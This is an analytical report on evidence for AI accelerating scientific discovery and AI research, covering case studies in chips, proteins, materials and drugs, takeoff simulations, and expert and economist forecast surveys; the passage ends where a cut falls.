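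Google says it has used AlphaChip in three generations of its AI chips, and that the wiring in the blocks AlphaChip laid out was 3.2, 4.5 and then 6.2 percent shorter than in its engineers' layouts. These gains are useful but much smaller than the speedup from several months to six hours. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that proposed a simplification to an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming chip. Engineers checked the simplification and adopted it.

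Checking that a chip design works usually takes longer than laying it out. In Wilson Research Group's 2024 survey for the design-software company Siemens EDA, only 14 percent of projects produced a working chip on the first attempt, and three quarters ran late. Each further attempt adds months of waiting for the factory. Faster layout would not shorten that wait, but AI that found more faults before manufacture could prevent some of the repeat attempts.

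### Structural biology

A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence, usually within minutes or hours. By 2022 the company had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, whereas experimenters had worked out about 200,000 structures in the previous fifty years.

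That thousandfold increase in available structures has had a far smaller effect on what laboratories produce. *AI in Science* (Innovation Growth Lab, 2025) found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures. Some of the difference may reflect which laboratories adopted the tool, since growing, well-funded groups are more likely to try something new and would have produced more anyway. Still, prediction seems to have helped people do more experiments rather than making experiments redundant, partly because a predicted shape makes raw experimental data easier to interpret.

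Experiments remain necessary because the predictions contain errors. Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data and found that even some very confident predictions were wrong in places (*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, 2024). A drug designer needs the exact shape of the small pocket where a molecule will bind, so an error there can spoil an otherwise accurate model.

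The longest step now is finding out what a protein does in a living cell and whether changing its behaviour helps a patient. Knowing the protein's static structure helps with both questions but isn't enough to answer either.

### Materials

GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, searched for new crystals in a similar way. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues (2023) reported 2.2 million candidate structures, of which 381,000 were calculated to be stable enough to be promising targets. Two materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Calculating that a crystal is stable also doesn't show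 how to make it.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was built to automate the making of new materials. Its robots mixed and heated powders and measured the products with X-rays, and software chose the next recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. In about two thirds of the claimed successes, the product was probably a known compound whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the prediction assumed.

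The robots had carried out the experiments, but the automated identification of the products failed. Such an error does more damage as a laboratory gets faster, because people have less time to look at each result. The lab was also slow relative to the number of predictions. At 58 targets in 17 days, one A-Lab would need about 300 years to try each of GNoME's 381,000 candidates once.

Robot laboratories for other kinds of work have reported these rates:

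| Laboratory | Experiments or tests | Time | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot at Liverpool, catalysts (2020) | 688 | 8 days | 86 |
| A-Lab, inorganic powders (2023) | 353 | 17 days | 21 |
| CRESt at MIT, fuel-cell catalysts (2025) | 3,500 | About 3 months | About 39 |

The figures come from Burger and colleagues (2020), *A mobile robotic chemist*; the A-Lab paper; and Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery*. The daily count depends as much on the type of experiment as on the quality of the robots, so the table shows no trend. CRESt tried more than 900 compositions and found a catalyst with 9.3 times the power density per dollar of pure palladium.

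Liquids are easier to handle in bulk. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed more than 36,000 reactions in an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. This suggests that automated laboratories will first reach high throughput with reactions that are small, quick and easy to measure.

Making a new material reliably in quantity and showing that it lasts usually takes longer than discovering it. A battery material that has to survive ten years of use needs either long tests or a shortened test that researchers have good reason to trust.

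The study that seemed to measure the whole path from discovery to prototype is worthless as evidence. Toner-Rodgers (2024), then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* to have followed 1,018 scientists at a large company that gave an AI tool to randomly chosen teams. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patent applications and produced 17 percent more product prototypes. Prominent economists praised it and newspapers covered it widely. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

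This study claimed to have random assignment in an industrial laboratory, with results traced from the first idea to a product, a combination no other study offered. Its most useful figures for this subject were the percentages that fell from discovery to prototype, because they seemed to measure how much of an early gain survives the later steps. Nobody has trustworthy figures to replace them.

### Medicine

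Drug development has the best records of how long each step takes. The table combines estimates for the early stages from Paul and colleagues (2010), *How to improve R&D productivity*, with trial data from the industry report *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (BIO and partners, 2021). The last column comes from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), who counted AI-discovered drugs in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*

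| Stage | Average length | All drugs that pass | AI-discovered drugs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, from target to candidate | 4.5 years | | |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 year | | |
| Phase I (mainly safety) | 2.3 years | 52% | 21 of 24 |
| Phase II (first test of benefit) | 3.6 years | 29% | 4 of 10 |
| Phase III (large comparison) | 3.3 years | 58% | Too few to count |
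| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% | |

Developing a drug takes about 16 years, and trials and review take up about two thirds of that time. If AI made discovery instantaneous and changed nothing else, a drug would arrive after 11.5 years, which is 1.4 times as fast. Phase II is the longest trial stage because it takes time to recruit suitable patients and then to see whether they improve.

Actual time savings in drug discovery have been substantial. Insilico Medicine says it took 18 months to get from a new biological target to a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Compared with the averages above, that saves three years out of sixteen. In a phase II trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo. The trial mainly tested safety, and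 with about 18 people in each group, the benefit needs confirmation. Promising early results are often not confirmed. Recursion, for example, dropped its drug REC-994 in 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm the benefits seen earlier.

Better success rates could matter more than faster discovery. About 8 percent of drugs that enter phase I are approved. If the AI-discovered drugs kept their success rates in phases I and II and matched other drugs after that, about 18 percent would be approved. The same number of trials would produce more than twice as many medicines, though each would still take over a decade to develop.

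The phase I result is encouraging, but it mostly shows that AI helps chemists design molecules that people can tolerate. A drug's effectiveness depends on whether its designers chose the right target, and the phase II evidence on that is very weak. Four successes among ten drugs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 12 and 74 percent, which includes the usual 29 percent. The count also stops at the end of 2023, before the newest systems could have influenced any drug in a completed trial. This lag will persist, because a drug that AI designs in 2026 will normally not finish phase II until the 2030s.

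### Evidence from millions of papers

Studies of publications cover more of science than any single case, but they measure papers and citations, which are loose proxies for discovery. The largest is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao and colleagues, 2026), which examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research teams more than a year earlier.

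Ambitious and well-funded scientists were probably more likely to take up AI, so the threefold difference does not measure AI's effect on a typical researcher. Much of the period was also before chatbots existed, when using AI usually meant training a specialised model on a large dataset.

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of recent systems. It compared scientists' output before and after their manuscripts first showed signs of AI-written text, and found increases of 24 to 89 percent, depending on the field and the authors' background. Much of the increase may come from faster writing. The study also found that polished prose, once a sign of careful work, no longer indicated a better paper when AI had helped to write it. Editors and reviewers therefore have more papers to assess and can rely less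 on the quality of the writing when assessing them.

Hao and colleagues also found that, across science as a whole, research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower than other research did, and that later papers citing the same AI-assisted work engaged with one another 22 percent less. They attribute this to AI drawing scientists towards problems with plenty of data. If they are right, extra effort crowds into the same areas, which lowers λ in the idea production function, so that doubling the effort yields less than double the discoveries. Robot laboratories could ease this crowding by producing data in neglected fields, if people choose to use them there.

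## Simulations of how fast an acceleration would run

Researchers use simulations to estimate whether the pace of progress will double again in three months or stay where it is, because measurements of how much AI helps with research today describe only a single moment. A simulation calculates how much research gets done in, say, a month and how much that improves the technology, then repeats the calculation for the next month with the improved technology. The arithmetic is easy, but people disagree about what the simulation should include. Results range from years of progress within a few months to Jones and Tonetti's slow path, on which output is 4 percent above trend after 20 years.

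### Computing power and the share of tasks automated

In 2023, Tom Davidson built an influential "compute-centric framework" that Cunningham and colleagues credit as an early formal model of AI takeoff. Its main quantity is effective training compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. As this rises, AI can do a larger share of the cognitive tasks that people are paid for. Some of those tasks are research on chips and algorithms, so automating them makes effective compute grow faster.

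Davidson defines takeoff as the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. His central estimate was about three years. It depends mostly on his guess that doing all the tasks requires about ten thousand times as much effective compute as doing 20 percent of them. If computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a ten-thousandfold increase takes 3.7 years even without feedback. A hundredfold gap would take less than two years and a millionfold gap more than five. Nobody has measured the gap, which makes it the least certain input as well as the most influential.

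Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) addresses a question raised by Davidson's approach: who pays for all the chips. It combines a model of AI development based on computing power, a rule for how AI takes over tasks, and a semi-endogenous growth model. The simulation calculates investment instead of taking it as an input. People in the model invest more when they expect automation to be profitable, and the extra output funds further investment. Adjustment costs make very rapid investment expensive. Without them, investors who foresaw explosive growth might try to build decades' worth of chip factories in a year.

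Users can change the settings and policies, so *GATE* produces a range of paths for growth and automation instead of a single forecast. The bottleneck formula from earlier illustrates the growth rates these paths can involve. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, and displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks, perfect automation of half of all tasks makes output four times as large. Output grows about 15 percent a year if this takes ten years, and less than 5 percent a year if it takes thirty. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as its extent. In *GATE*, that speed depends on how much effective compute each further task requires, which is as uncertain as Davidson's gap.

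### Acceleration from software alone

Factories and power stations take years to build, so the fastest scenarios don't rely on new ones. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI that had automated AI research could keep speeding up its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. They conclude that it could, because evidence on returns to software research suggests that the feedback might outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

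Eth and Davidson also examine two obstacles. Training a new system from scratch takes months, so if every gain required a three-month training run, there could be only four rounds of improvement a year. Testing new algorithms also often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. They think there are workarounds for both. For example, a laboratory that doubles the efficiency of training can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. This shortens each round but uses up some of the gain. The need for experiments is harder to dismiss, since one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests that extra thinking can readily replace computing power and the other suggests that it can't.

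Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what would happen if AI fully automated AI research. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years in less than one at about 20 percent. The three main inputs to their model are how much faster software improves at the moment of full automation, the return to research, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They draw values for these inputs at random many times and count the outcomes.

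A simplified version shows why the two probabilities are so far apart. Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year, and λ, the exponent for working in parallel, is one half. Full automation immediately multiplies the pace by the initial speed-up. The pace then rises or falls depending on the return.

| Initial speed-up | Return to research | Time for 3 years of software progress | Time for 10 years of software progress |
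|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 0.7 | 6.5 months | 5 years |
| 8 times | 1.2 | 4 months | 10 months |
| 8 times | 2 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 16 months | 3.3 years |

Three years of progress can fit into one year even with a return well below 1, provided the initial speed-up is large. The return matters much more for ten years of progress, because feedback has longer to act. The table somewhat overstates the speed of overall progress because it covers only software. If half of recent AI progress came from additional chips, three years of total progress would require six years' worth of software progress.

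The limit on software is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, and had others review the answers. In a reply to readers, one of the two researchers accepts that the true uncertainty is much greater than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. A wider range would mostly affect how far an explosion could go, and a low return or a shortage of computing power for experiments could still stop it before it got that far.

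### One run of the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates AI research within a few years. The group's current model divides this process into stages. The first stage is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next stage is a superhuman AI researcher, at which point the company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. Later stages include AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

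*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also gives a simpler way to estimate by hand when the automated coder will arrive. It requires three numbers: how much AI speeds up coding now, how quickly that benefit doubles, and how large it will be when the automated coder arrives. The benefit is the speed-up minus one, since a speed-up of one means no help.

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20. The run goes like this:

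| Date | Benefit (speed-up minus one) | Speed of coding compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 | 2 times |
| January 2027 | 2 | 3 times |
| June 2027 | 4 | 5 times |
| November 2027 | 8 | 9 times |
| April 2028 | 16 | 17 times |
| May 2028 | 19 | 20 times |

The final speed-up has little effect on the date. Using the full model's value of 32 instead of 20 would delay the automated coder only until about September 2028. The other inputs matter far more. If AI speeds up coding by 4 percent today, roughly the effect METR measured among the newcomers in its second trial, the date moves to spring 2030. If AI already makes coding four times as fast, the date moves to autumn 2027. With a doubling time of ten months, the date is early 2030.

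The doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months, so the benefit (the speed-up minus one) grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was ahead of the longer-term trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who think the benefit is growing more slowly. If people exaggerated equally in both surveys, the doubling time would not change much. But the earlier survey covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so its respondents may not be comparable to those in the later one.

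The full model also calculates how much research speeds up when coding does. This depends partly on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The AI Futures Project estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much out of the same experiments as a median one. The authors' median estimates of how steeply AI's taste improves range from 2.3 to 3 on the model's scale. According to an AI Futures Project comparison, this difference accounts for most of their disagreement about what happens after the automated coder arrives.

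Before August, the model relied on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete. One parameter in that version determined whether each further doubling of task length would be easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing that parameter alone could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33, which makes its assumptions easier to see but doesn't make them correct.

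The August version can also use coding speed-ups or the leading AI company's revenue to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates, since he had chosen the inputs before seeing the results. This agreement is weaker support than three independent estimates would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been biased towards confirming their existing beliefs. Eli Lifland had also seen the simple version's results before setting his own inputs.

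The four main models differ in what they include:

| Model | Main inputs | What drives the acceleration | Output | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Effective compute, compute needed for each share of tasks | Automated tasks speed up chip and software research | Time from 20 to 100 percent automation | The size of the compute gap |
| *GATE* | Investment, effective compute, returns to research | Output pays for chips, which automate more work | Paths of growth and automation | The compute needed for each further task |
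| Davidson and Houlden | Initial speed-up, return to research, limit on software | Better software does more software research | Years of progress in one year | How far software can improve |
| AI Futures Project | Coding speed-up, research taste, computing power | Faster coding, then better choice of experiments | Dates of each stage | How quickly research taste improves |

The six-year simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues lies between the broad and narrow approaches because it combines full automation of software research with a little automation everywhere else.

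### When computing power grows more slowly

All the fast simulations need computing power from somewhere. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examine what happens if its growth falters. They measure AI by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, which METR calls its time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective training compute. Algorithms improve according to the usual idea production function, but the only research effort in it is the computing power used for experiments. In the long run, this gives

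growth of time horizon = *s* × (1 + *r*) × growth of computing power

where *s* is the percentage rise in the horizon from one percent more effective compute and *r* is the return to research. More computing power helps twice, by training larger systems and by making better algorithms possible. The time horizon had been doubling every seven months. If *s* and *r* stay the same and computing power starts growing at half its former rate, the doubling time rises to fourteen months.

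Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing, in which growth slows from about 2028. With these projections, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay is seven years for 80 percent reliability, because higher reliability comes later and more of the remaining progress falls in the years of slower growth. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason, so a slowdown has the largest effect on the most important milestones.

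They tested one part of the model on two families of AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members have similar algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The model predicts that each doubling of compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor at every scale. After allowing for differences between families and tests, this relationship explained about 91 percent of the variation in 30 data points. The curve levelled off somewhat for the largest systems, but correcting for how efficiently each system had used its training compute improved the fit. The result is reasonable support for the constant *s*, but it comes from only two families and does not test whether algorithms depend on computing power alone.

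That second assumption rules out a software explosion. If machine researchers can find better algorithms using the same chips, progress can continue without more computing power. In an appendix, adding human researchers as an input gives the same result if growth in their number slows along with growth in computing power, as it might when a company runs short of money. AI researchers are different because better software lets the same chips run more of them.

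In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, AI's abilities can't grow twice as fast unless computing power does too. The doubled pace at Anthropic is some evidence against this, since METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it. Anthropic might have increased its computing power for experiments much faster than for training, but the simplest explanation is that something other than computing power also matters.

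Cunningham and colleagues, including the economist Basil Halperin, have warned that limited funding could still slow the growth of computing power. If the world spent half a percent of its output on AI computing and doubled that spending every year while output grew by 3 percent a year, the spending would exceed the world's total output in about eight years. Spending growth would have to slow long before then unless AI had made the economy grow much faster. Cheaper chips would postpone the problem, since each dollar would buy more computing power. A software explosion might avoid it by finishing within a year or two, before the money ran out.

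Simulations that treat growth in computing power as given can therefore be too optimistic about the 2030s even if they are roughly right about the next two years. *GATE* is better suited to the later period because it requires the returns from automation to justify each round of investment.

### The models against events in 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* can be checked most directly, because its detailed scenario included many statements about 2025 and 2026. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario had done well on the automation of coding in early 2026 but badly on China, where the government had not merged the country's AI projects as described. Public attention to AI, as measured by the survey the scenario used, had also grown much less than predicted.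 The AI Futures Project was grading its own work and was free to choose the measures and how to combine them.

A separate model for the scenario had a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond the automated coder. Lifland had distrusted the model and set his own median at 2030. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, and he again moved his personal forecast later than the model's to allow for unnoticed mistakes.

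The model contained one such mistake until shortly before the August update. It assumed that a company could apply new algorithms without spending time retraining its AI systems. When the authors added the training time, very fast takeoffs became less likely. Random sampling would not have revealed the omission, because sampling varies the numbers in a model but not its steps.

The August model then failed a test within three months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. A speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three. That speed-up was also five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although in August the effect of AI on research had been one of the measures furthest behind the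 scenario.

Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. If people supply a third of research effort and computing power supplies the rest, their productivity would have to rise almost fivefold, even if λ is one. That is compatible with the gains Anthropic's staff report for themselves, but far above those in METR's own survey.

Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated runs that matched the 1.7 figure. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because AI's contribution had then grown less steeply than in most of the other runs. They also tried simpler extrapolations, which start from different measurements:

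| Trend extended into the future | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up added by each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down. Before the update, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of one before 2029. Most of the dates in the table depend on information from a single company, so they are not several independent confirmations. The filtered model is even weaker evidence. If the original model lacks some important mechanism, the few runs that match METR's figure may do so only because of unusual settings, which could make their later course misleading. Lifland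 and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure and reached no firm conclusion.

The 1.7 figure is also very uncertain, because METR would not be surprised if the pace had really risen to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one instead of doubling. If AI still accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.06 or 1.4 times the earlier one, so AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.2 or 2.1. METR's lower estimate for models from all developers implies about 1.3. A filter set at 1.3 would keep a different and probably slower group of runs.

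In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that forecasts should have shortened but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and argues that much of the evidence was available months before METR's report.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the more fundamental objection that forecasters rely on tidy benchmark tasks. It compares their projections with OpenAI's data on the length of real research tasks that its AI completes 80 percent of the time. From June to October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart projected. The data cover only four months at one company, and Naam's data and METR's assessment concern different companies. But agents also did worst on messy tasks in the controlled experiments, and a simulation can't correct for this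 if its starting numbers come from work that is easy to score.

Davidson's 2023 model and *GATE* are harder to check, because nobody keeps a record of the share of all cognitive tasks that AI could perform. Davidson and Houlden's probabilities apply only after AI research is fully automated, which has not happened. The filtered AI Futures model can be checked much sooner, since half of its runs produce a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027.

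## Surveys and forecasts of a research acceleration

The simulations rely on judgement for numbers that nobody has measured. Surveys collect the judgement of many more people, most of whom have no model to defend. Their answers vary widely, partly because "acceleration" means something different in almost every questionnaire.

### What machine-learning researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asks how likely technological progress is to become dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast, within a given time after that point. The median answer was 20 percent for the first two years in the 2016 survey and 80 percent for the first thirty years in the 2022 survey,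 so the typical respondent thought a dramatic speed-up was likely within thirty years but unlikely within two.

AI Impacts also asks respondents to judge the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that if AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent in 2022 thought there was about an even chance that this was broadly correct. That is surprisingly high for such a strong claim, but "about even" was the middle option of five, which people without a firm opinion tend to choose.

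The questions have hardly changed between rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the answers are comparable over time. The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 20,000 researchers were invited, 10 percent responded, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. They gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2042. The corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

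When AI Impacts instead asked when machines could take over every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2098. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job, so this date should not be 56 years later than the one for tasks. The wording changed the answer about three times as much as eight years of AI progress did. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers now expect advanced AI sooner than they used to, but poor evidence about the year it will arrive.

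The sample also under-represents the people closest to automated research, because AI Impacts drew its names from conferences where leading AI companies now publish less. The respondents answered before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 existed.

### A threefold acceleration

METR (2025) asked a more precise question in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute, the main quantity in Davidson's 2023 model, would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace. Eight experts on AI forecasting gave a median of 20 percent. Ten superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 8 percent.

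Both groups then gave forecasts on the assumption that AI had outperformed people at month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5 percent. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have come from the superforecasters' doubt that AI would reach that level. On the assumption that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

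The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a year in which world energy consumption doubled or halved. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, but the superforecasters were divided on this and pointed to physical obstacles.

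METR describes the pilot's results as only suggestive. The pilot included just eighteen people, and only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. Effective compute also rises when companies buy more chips, so a burst of spending could meet the question's condition without any automated research, though both groups thought that unlikely.

The Institute also runs a much larger panel of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies say is imminent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general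 intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. To meet the definition, an AI has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system could automate AI research long before it qualified as artificial general intelligence.

The Institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* describes a correction: the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow could still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

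### Economists on growth under very capable AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated how good AI will become from how it will affect the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast American economic growth, first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, and then assuming slow, moderate or "rapid" progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years-long research projects in months or days, and powers robots that can help in any home or factory.

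| Median forecast for 2045–2049, per year | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, everything considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth after rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| TFP growth, everything considered | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| TFP growth after rapid AI progress | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

In the rapid scenario, the AI experts expect considerably more output than the economists do but no faster growth in TFP, presumably because they expect the additional output to come from building more machines. American TFP has recently grown by about 1 percent a year, so both groups expect its growth to speed up by a factor of about 2.5. A century of progress at the recent rate would then take forty years.

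The forecasts behind these medians were very uncertain. For GDP growth in the rapid scenario, the economists' median 10th and 90th percentile estimates were 1 and 7 percent, and the AI experts' were 2.3 and 9.3 percent. Karger and colleagues pooled the AI experts' answers and found at least a 10 percent chance of growth of 10 percent or more. Still, no group's median came near 30 percent, the threshold for explosive growth in much of the literature.

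On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and a "moderate" one, in which AI is an effective collaborator in most fields, 47 percent. They still expected modest growth, most commonly because new technologies spread slowly. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. The economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

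Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and got a final sample of 121. The survey took about eight hours, and people willing to spend that long on it are probably unusual, though weighting the economists' answers to match the people invited made little difference to the results.

### Researchers who are automating their own work

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

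They disagreed about how hard that path would be. Most of those at leading companies thought it was clear and needed only incremental progress, whereas academics more often thought it would require conceptual breakthroughs. Eleven of the 25 mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. The later experiment by Kirgis and colleagues supports that expectation.

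The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of their 25 participants through recommendations and personal contacts. Two earlier interview studies, by Owen and by Leibowich and colleagues, covered eight and five researchers, respectively. These studies are useful for understanding the reasons researchers give for their views, but the number who hold each view is weak evidence of how common it is in the profession.

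### Forecasts from people with a stake

The earliest dates come from people who run AI companies. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI that builds its own successor without human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is a target rather than a forecast, and companies often set targets they have a good chance of missing.

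Clark also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with 21 others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They write that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years and that the possibility of full automation in that time should be taken seriously. They give no probability of an intelligence explosion.

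The paper cites "tentative extrapolations" in which AI can complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. These use METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and assume that this length keeps doubling about every three months, as it has recently. At that rate, if AI could do one-day tasks in September 2026, it could do tasks of 128 working days, or about six months, by June 2028. If the doubling time returned to the earlier seven months, it could do tasks of eight working days by then.

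Chan, Winter and colleagues also calculate that once machines do all AI research, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They use the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which puts λ, the exponent for working in parallel, at 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, even though some duplicate one another's work. If λ were 0.5 and the return to research stayed the same, the tenfold rise would take three to four years. The calculation ignores the possibility of a shortage of computing power for experiments, which could prevent the tenfold rise.

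The paper is more cautious about other technologies than its title suggests. It accepts that even AI that generally surpasses people might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials, and regulation all take time.

### Why economists and AI researchers differ

Definitions account for part of the difference. These are some of the events that people have in mind when they discuss an acceleration or an intelligence explosion:

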